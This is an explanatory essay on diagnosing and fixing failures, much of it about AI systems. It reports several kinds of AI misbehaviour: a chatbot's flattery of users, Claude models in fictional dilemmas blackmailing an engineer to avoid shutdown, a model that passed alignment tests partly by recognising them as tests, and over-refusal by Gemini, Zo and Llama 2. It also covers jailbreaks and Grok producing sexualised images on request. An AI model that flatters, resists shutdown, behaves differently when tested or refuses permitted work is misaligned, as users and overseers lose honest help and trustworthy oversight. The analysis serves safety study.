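Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted a wrong lens. The investigators had identified the second lens as a cause, but the hospital had mostly asked people to be more careful.

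One recurrence cannot show that weak fixes generally fail. A research review by Peerally and colleagues found that hospital investigators often settle for weaker solutions such as reminders, partly because local teams lack expertise in designing stronger ones. Hospitals carry out an estimated 45% to 70% of recommended actions, so even a good recommendation may never be carried out. The review also found few studies of how well the resulting fixes work, so there is better evidence that investigators choose weak fixes than there is on how much safer strong ones would make patients.

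Uber had tried weak fixes before the Tempe crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the crash was not among them, and supervisors seem never to have reviewed that operator's recordings. Retraining and dismissing individuals did nothing about the operators nobody had checked. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away for several seconds, sound a chime and notify a supervisor. The cameras are a stronger fix than a rule, but they still depend on the operator responding. Keeping Volvo's automatic braking on is stronger still, because it can work even if the operator doesn't respond.

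A fix based on a correct diagnosis can work and still be the wrong one. Card retells a popular story used to teach five whys, in which bright lights at the Washington Monument attract midges, which attract spiders, which attract pigeons, whose droppings have to be cleaned off with harsh chemicals. The real case was at the Lincoln Memorial, where pigeons were not a problem and the damage came from the water used to wash off the midges. Turning the lights on an hour later cut the midges by about 85%, but nobody had considered what visitors wanted. Tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back to their old schedule.

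Even some of these critics defend root cause analysis. Peerally and colleagues call it promising and argue for using professional investigators, analysing many incidents together, and checking whether fixes work. Card accepts that it can lead to important learning and improvement, and objects mainly to doing it with five whys. Better methods would not fully solve the problem, because organisations sometimes stop investigating when they reach a convenient cause.

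### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model can list possible causes in seconds, which makes it useful for suggesting hypotheses but risky as a source of conclusions. Sidhu and colleagues describe work by Mylius (2024), who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. The candidates can only be as good as the reports. Given only the first news stories about Tempe, a model could draw a sensible tree about a distracted operator and poor street lighting, but it would miss that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, because those stories didn't include that fact.

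In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested how well models diagnose failures from written summaries. They collected 950 public reports of incidents at five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub, removed sentences that gave away the cause or the remedy, and asked models to supply both. For 125 of the incidents, people checked the answers of three models: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

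| Result | Causes (375 answers) | Remedies (375 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 (26%) | 97 (26%) |
| Wrong: contained invented facts | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong: faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Wrong: declined to answer for lack of evidence | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong: other | 103 | 66 |

Only seven of the 99 correct causes were precise, and most of the others left out details. Invention was the most common named type of error for causes, but it accounted for fewer than a third of the wrong answers. It was far more common for remedies, at 64%. Invented causes are a particular problem because they sound plausible, so a team may spend days on one or make a change because of it.

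In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer prevented customers of Google's cloud services from attaching files to support requests. The model's diagnosis was a problem with "the backend service, API, or database", which is vague enough to fit almost any failed upload. This answer still scored well on automatic measures that compare its wording with the official explanation, because it repeated the symptoms correctly. A company that used such measures to choose a diagnostic tool could end up with one that is poor at explaining failures, even if it describes them well.

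The test was also very hard because the models had no logs, code or measurements. An engineer with the same short summary might not have identified the load balancer either. The best answer would often have been that the summary did not contain enough evidence, but the models gave that answer in only 16 of 375 cases, and the scoring counted it as wrong. The result is better evidence of how readily models guess than of how well they would diagnose a failure with full access to the system.

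The three models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Tran and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.2 in their automatic comparison, where its causes scored below GPT-4.1's on similarity of meaning at all five services. Those scores depend on wording, so they do not show that GPT-5.2 was worse at diagnosis. The 26% is a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do, especially when they can examine the code, as Opus 4.7 did when it found Anthropic's caching bug.

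A team can reduce the risk of acting on an invented cause by asking a model for several possible causes, the evidence for each, and a test that would rule each one out. For the failed uploads, the team might reverse the latest configuration change on one server and try to attach a file. The result would be useful whether a model or an engineer made the suggestion.

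## Chatbot habits learned in training

When a model has learned a bad habit in training, ablation is slow and expensive because each test requires retraining the model. Developers therefore often rely on indirect evidence, such as when the habit appeared, which users saw it most, and which responses the training rewarded. OpenAI has described two such investigations, one into GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and the other into its later models' habit of mentioning goblins.

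### How GPT-4o came to flatter

By April 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

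An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model produces one frank reply and one flattering reply. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The click signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

- Frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
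- Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above one third.

| Weight on clicks | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

Suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2 to the weight on clicks. Each change looks safe when tested alone, but together they make the model flatter users. OpenAI has not published its real reward weights.

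OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, published days later, kept user feedback as a likely contributor and added the weakened primary signal. It also named ChatGPT's memory, which had made flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The two explanations suggest different fixes. Removing user feedback from training would be enough if it were the whole problem, but if the primary signal was too weak, some other addition could overwhelm it again.

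Neither account reports an ablation. Testing every combination of just the three changes OpenAI named would have required training eight versions of the model.

Outside evidence suggests that users reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A reward based on clicks would probably reflect that preference.

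One of OpenAI's proposed remedies was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But if people want to return to a chatbot that flatters them, a measure based on continued use could reward flattery too. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because people may tire of flattery after months of it.

### Why OpenAI released the update

The staff who tested the model before release worried mostly about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

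OpenAI released the update despite some expert testers' unease, mainly because of the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because it partly measured thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. The experts' judgement was vaguer, but it did not depend on whether users felt pleased.

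Their doubts look more decisive in hindsight than they could have at the time, and a company that delayed every release over a vague unease would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested those doubts, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and counting how many each one endorsed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the decision to release the update. Separately, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to change how the model behaves.

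### From flattery to coldness

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. According to Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically not to flatter, and the share of flattering responses in OpenAI's own tests fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Gizmodo also found the new model "sometimes even cold".

Many users agreed, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on how the tests defined flattery, since telling someone they asked a good question is itself mild flattery.

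GPT-5's coldness looks like an overcorrection, but the complaints may have had other causes. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes how OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning. The router, which picks a model for each request, failed at launch. OpenAI then restored paying users' access to the older models. Some who wanted GPT-4o back probably missed its warmth, while others may have wanted a model that worked as they expected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

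OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* describes an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations with people in distress by 65% to 80%.

### Whether OpenAI removed the cause

The rollback removed whatever the April update had added, but sycophancy predated it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues that found larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. The update therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency. Researchers still disagree about its cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines when sycophancy emerges in training and, as its title suggests, disputes the usual explanation that models learn it from people's preferences.

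Outside tests suggest that OpenAI reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the chat version of GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o and pushed back more. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

Newer models have the problem too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in multi-turn conversations. In 390 scenarios the model should have resisted the user, and in another 110 it should have supported the user, who was right. *FIGS* ran each scenario twice, the second time with a system prompt that told the model to put accuracy first. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

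| Model | Gave in when it should have resisted | Same, with accuracy prompt | Failed when support was right | Same, with accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made them all worse at supporting users who deserved it. GPT-5's users complained about the same kind of overcorrection. If the test had contained only scenarios that tested for sycophancy, the prompt would have looked like a complete success. 94% of the failures that the evaluators cited came after the model's first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would miss most of them.

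*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. It measured sycophancy by counting the arguments each model gave for and against what a person was already inclined to do. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two OpenAI models in its main experiment.

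These figures can't be combined into a single trend because the studies measure different things. In one test, researchers check whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. In another, they describe a quarrel from each side in turn and check whether the model tells both people they did nothing wrong. Results also depend on whether researchers use a chat app or a developer interface, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

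Even the same test can produce different results a few weeks apart. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5, obtained through the developer interface, with results from the same test in August. GPT-5's pattern of good and bad behaviour had reversed, while GPT-4o's had hardly changed. The fall from 14.5% to under 6% on OpenAI's own test is therefore good evidence of improvement on that test, but weaker evidence of how often users meet flattery.

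### Tracing the goblins

One of OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy led indirectly to the goblins, which nobody had reason to test for. In April 2025 the company promised users a choice of default personalities. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) reports that reducing sycophancy was a main purpose of the feature, and that every personality met OpenAI's internal standard for it.

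In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

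That was a fair judgement of the harm, since an occasional mention of a goblin hurts nobody. But such a large jump straight after a release suggested that training had taught the model something unintended. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious, and by then it had started training GPT-5.5.

The breakthrough came from splitting the responses by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

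(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt for the Nerdy personality told the model to be playful with language, which might have been enough to explain the mentions of goblins without any effect from training. OpenAI therefore took responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning and, for each task, compared the scores of those that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures.

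To explain the third of goblin mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy system prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the company had applied the reward only with the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

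### How the habit fed itself

OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own responses as training data then strengthened the habit. The loop has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses happen to mention a goblin.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those responses as examples for further training.
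5. The model learns from the examples that goblins are normal, and writes more of them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why OpenAI needed to change both the reward and the data. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 10 of every 10,000 responses. Training the next model on its responses carries over 80% of that rate, and the reward adds another 5 per 10,000.

| Change | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
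|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Remove the reward only | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Filter the reused data only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes a perfect filter. OpenAI's search of the GPT-5.5 training data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter for goblins alone would have missed the other creatures, and one that removed every mention of an animal would have damaged answers about biology. Some of the habit might also survive in text that never mentions these creatures, as in the owl experiment.

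### How strong the goblin diagnosis is

OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks, which gives good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. The evidence that this reward caused the habit everywhere is less direct, because mentions of goblins would also have increased both with and without the Nerdy prompt if some other part of training had encouraged them. To rule this out, OpenAI could have trained two copies of a small model, one with the reward and one without, but its account doesn't report such an experiment.

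The data loop is plausible, but OpenAI has not shown how much it contributed. The training data contained goblins, so the model could have learned the habit there. But a model that already mentioned goblins often would have put them in the data whether or not they had much effect on the next model.

The evidence since OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 is consistent with the diagnosis. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell, as expected, because that personality had produced most of them. But they were more common in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, than they had been in GPT-5.4 outside that personality. The withdrawal removed the setting where the habit was most visible, but the next model had already learned it. The best test would be a later model trained without the reward and on filtered data, but OpenAI published its account before it had results from one.

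The goblin diagnosis is still much better supported than the diagnosis of GPT-4o's flattery, partly because the symptom was easier to measure. OpenAI could count how often the word "goblin" appeared in millions of responses, but no single word identifies flattery, and some praise is deserved.

### Whether training on the reported failure generalises

Once a team has examples of a bad habit, an obvious fix is to train the model on similar situations in which it behaves well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with fictional dilemmas in which Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

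The researchers considered three causes. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled mainly on the gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think that, without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

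Several experiments support this. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs helped, and so did adding tools to the existing safety exercises, even though the model didn't need the tools. Further reinforcement learning improved the behaviour, which counts against the first two causes. The successful fixes are weaker evidence than the other results, because good examples might help regardless of what caused the problem.

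The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
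| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of the right action helped only a little. Examples that also gave good reasons worked much better. Examples in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice still did as well as the largest set of test-like ones, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Their success depended heavily on their quality. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

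The training sets differed more on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on these audits. The advice examples produced the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make matters worse in one respect, because the test stops detecting a problem the model still has.

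Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such cases. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. It also did well on alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal sense of being tested. More generally, penalising a visible symptom can teach a model to hide it.

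For the refund chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be to train it on hundreds of conversations in which it correctly refuses a 90-day refund. It might then handle refunds correctly but still promise customers free repairs and next-day delivery, because it learned a rule about refunds rather than to check the shop's policy. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the reported case sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards, so the team has to know whether its problem is that narrow.

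Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic still "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now spends more time looking inside the model for the causes of unwanted behaviour. The model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to those causes, because newer models can reason more without writing it down.

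Some training aimed at specific failures also works outside the conditions it was developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

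This is consistent with Anthropic's results. The agents had to improve the model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it much less capable, and the study reports how the most successful of their many attempts generalised. A team that trains on one set of complaints and checks the result against similar complaints has neither advantage. Public tests also already existed for the ten failures, while a team dealing with a newly reported habit may have to build its own.

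## Blocks, filters and added instructions

Training a model out of an unwanted behavior takes time, and the improvement may not carry over to new situations. Developers therefore often leave the weights unchanged and limit what the model receives, what it can show, or who can use it. The table compares five common fixes of this kind.

| Fix | What it can reach | Usual speed | Signs that it hides a symptom or overcorrects |
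|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a label | One answer from a system that sorts things into fixed categories | Hours | The same confusion appears in another product |
| Blocking words or topics | Requests or replies that mention them | Hours | Rewording gets past the block; harmless mentions don't |
| Filtering outputs | Replies that a separate check judges harmful | Minutes to adjust, weeks to build | Harmless requests fail more often |
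| Adding a system prompt line | Behaviour in every conversation | Minutes to hours | The opposite failure appears |
| Restricting or pausing a feature | Everything the feature does, for the users affected | Hours | Other users, or another route to the same model, still get the failure |

### The missing gorillas

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts and searches people's pictures, labelled photos of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from using the label and promised longer-term fixes. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) cites two former employees who said that the training images had included too few Black people and that Google had asked too few of its staff to test the app before release. Removing the label kept the app from repeating the error but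 addressed neither cause.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of Google Photos with 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked, as did searches for capuchin monkeys that left out the word "monkey". The block had apparently grown by 2023, when The New York Times ran its own test and the app found lemurs but none of the apes or monkeys in the collection.

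The software had probably improved by then. Google Lens, the company's image search tool, did not label a gorilla but returned photos of other gorillas. Google also said it had diversified its training images. But users could not judge any improvement, because the block hid correct labels as well as wrong ones.

The block also had no effect on other products. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, a person familiar with the incident told The New York Times. Google fixed that fault before release.

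There is still a good argument for keeping the block. If, to use invented figures, the improved software mistook a person for an ape once in 100 million photos, and users uploaded a billion photos of people a day, the app would produce about ten such labels a day to offer a search that few people need. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while" because the harm of a mistake outweighed the benefit. Google gave the same reason in 2023.

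### A chatbot that avoided whole topics

Blocking a topic is harder than removing a label, because people can raise a topic in many ways. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and soon took it offline, after users goaded it into racist posts. In a statement included in eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo*, the company blamed a coordinated effort by some users. That was one cause, but the statement did not explain why the effort worked.

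Nine months after shutting down Tay, Microsoft launched a successor, Zo. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo refused to discuss politics, including Brexit and Black Lives Matter.

Microsoft wanted to prevent abuse with its chatbot Zo but blocked subjects instead, so the restrictions stopped harmless messages and missed harmful replies. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a reporter told Zo about being bullied for being Muslim, and Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. According to Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*, it refused any mention of the Qur'an or the Torah but allowed discussion of Christianity. Yet Shah's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* describes a 2017 conversation with BuzzFeed News in which Zo called the Qur'an "very violent".

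### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and within three weeks it stopped the feature from producing images of people. Some of those images were historically wrong, and some requests got no image. Writing for Google, Raghavan (2024) said in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the feature had two faults.

The first fault was an overcorrection. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. But the tuning did not allow for requests that should not produce a range, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. The second fault was that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive.

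These faults needed different repairs. An instruction to respect historical facts might have helped with the first but not the second. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model's weights or only its instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much Google had to rebuild.

The pause stopped both faults, but it also blocked every legitimate picture of a person. Google at least made ending the pause conditional on significant improvement and extensive testing. It began to restore the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model.

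### What a filter blocks by mistake

Refusing a harmless request, as Gemini did, is called over-refusal. Even an accurate filter can cause a lot of it when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That is about 21 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one it blocks.

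If *h* is the harmful share of requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, a filter blocks *f*(1 − *h*) ÷ (*d* × *h*) harmless requests for each harmful one it blocks. The table shows how this ratio changes when one figure changes at a time.

| Harmful share | Detection | False alarms | Harmful requests missed per 100,000 | Harmless requests blocked per 100,000 | Harmless blocked for each harmful one blocked |
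|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 1 | 1,998 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 50 | 1,980 | 2.1 |

Reducing false alarms lowers the ratio of harmless to harmful blocked requests much more than improving detection, which hardly changes it. A team can also send the blocked requests to a slower, more careful second check. If that check releases 90% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, about 200 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones stay blocked. The ratio falls from 21 to 2.2, but five more harmful requests get through. The second check examines only about 2% of the traffic.

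A ratio of 21 may be acceptable for a filter that stops images of child abuse but far too high for one that stops swearing. The team has to compare the harm the filter prevents with the harm it causes, which it can do only by sampling the blocked requests. A count of blocked requests alone would make this filter look very active and useful.

Some filters make more mistakes on text about particular groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that scored comments for toxicity and gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". The word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The researchers added harmless text containing such words to the training data, which reduced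 the bias without making the model less accurate overall. This corrected what the model had learned, which a list of exempt words would not have done.

Word lists can do similar damage earlier, when developers use them to clean training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined a filter that removed every web page containing a listed word. It removed 42% of the pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

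System prompts can cause over-refusal too. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with the system prompt Meta supplied and 14% without it. Meta stopped including the prompt by default because of false refusals. Models and prompts have changed a lot since, but the accuracy prompt in the 2026 *FIGS* tests had a similar side effect.

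Newer filters can be far more precise than the one in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. With that false alarm rate, the filter in the example would block about four harmless requests for each harmful one.

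### Grok's repeated failures

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It answers users publicly on the social network X, and people can also use it privately. It had three widely reported failures between May 2025 and January 2026.

| Failure | Stated cause | Fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa | An unauthorised change to the system prompt | Reversed the change, published the prompts, promised more checks and constant monitoring | A different failure in July |
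| July 2025: antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler | A code update that restored old instructions | Removed the old code, restructured the system, published the new prompt | Musk also blamed the underlying model |
| January 2026: sexualised images of real people | Musk mentioned "adversarial hacking" of prompts | Limited image generation to paying users, then blocked some images | Reporters could still make such images |

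*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes a precedent for the May failure. In February, without asking anyone to confirm the change, an employee instructed Grok in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users noticed the instruction and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that the employee had not yet absorbed the company's culture and that the system was working as it should.

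Three months later, someone changed the prompt without authorisation again. This time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had circumvented its code review and promised measures to stop employees from bypassing review. Space Daily lists public prompts and a round-the-clock monitoring team among the other fixes. These fixes were stronger than blaming an individual because they could limit what the next employee did. But they may not have covered everything, since Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll and, according to The Decoder (2025), xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

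The diagnosis of the July failure changed within days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added a published instruction over the July 4 weekend telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed the instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The next day, Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

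In a July 12 statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the Grok team instead blamed an update on the night of July 7 that had unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The team used ablations to identify three harmful lines, according to the part of the statement quoted by Willison (2025). One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat the hatred in hateful threads. The third told it to be engaging and reply like a human.

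If xAI's account is right, the checks on unauthorised edits that it promised in May would not have prevented this failure, because the lines arrived in a code update. Publishing the prompt would have exposed them only if the published version matched the instructions Grok was running on.

The same day, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in through the foundation model, the large model on which Grok is built. Both explanations could be true, since a model that has learned from hateful text may need only a few words to reproduce it. Removing three lines from the prompt takes minutes, but if Musk was right, xAI needed a new model. xAI could have measured how much each cause contributed by running the corrected prompt on several hundred hostile threads and counting the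 hateful replies that remained.

### Restricting Grok's images

In December 2025 xAI added its image editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could alter a photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). X's usual check for child abuse images compared uploads with a database of known ones, so it would not automatically catch a new image made by AI.

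xAI first limited image generation to paying users. That makes people easier to identify, but does not stop a subscriber from undressing someone in a photo, and Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports critics calling it "not effective". X then announced a block on using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing. The company's statement, quoted by DW, said that this applied to all users. X also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

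Nine reporters tested Grok's new limits on sexualized images for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and told it that the people pictured had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the full account in the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok's public account no longer produced as many of these images. But the private chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests for sexualized images in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

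The block therefore reduced public harm but left another route to the same ability open. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of further improvement, because a gap of that size could be chance and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the two tests. The result also counts against "adversarial hacking" as the main explanation, because the reporters had simply asked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026 WIRED found sexualised fakes of well-known women still on the platform, and that xAI removed the ones WIRED had found.

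Regulators have not settled who was at fault. The investigation by Ofcom, the British media regulator, was still open in October and by then focused on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was continuing in December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk.

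### Whether Grok's failures share a cause

The immediate cause was a prompt edit in May, a code update in July, and a feature with too few limits in January. Former employees described broader conditions to Siddiqui and colleagues: Musk promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent using Grok, the company loosened its rules on sexual material, and its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

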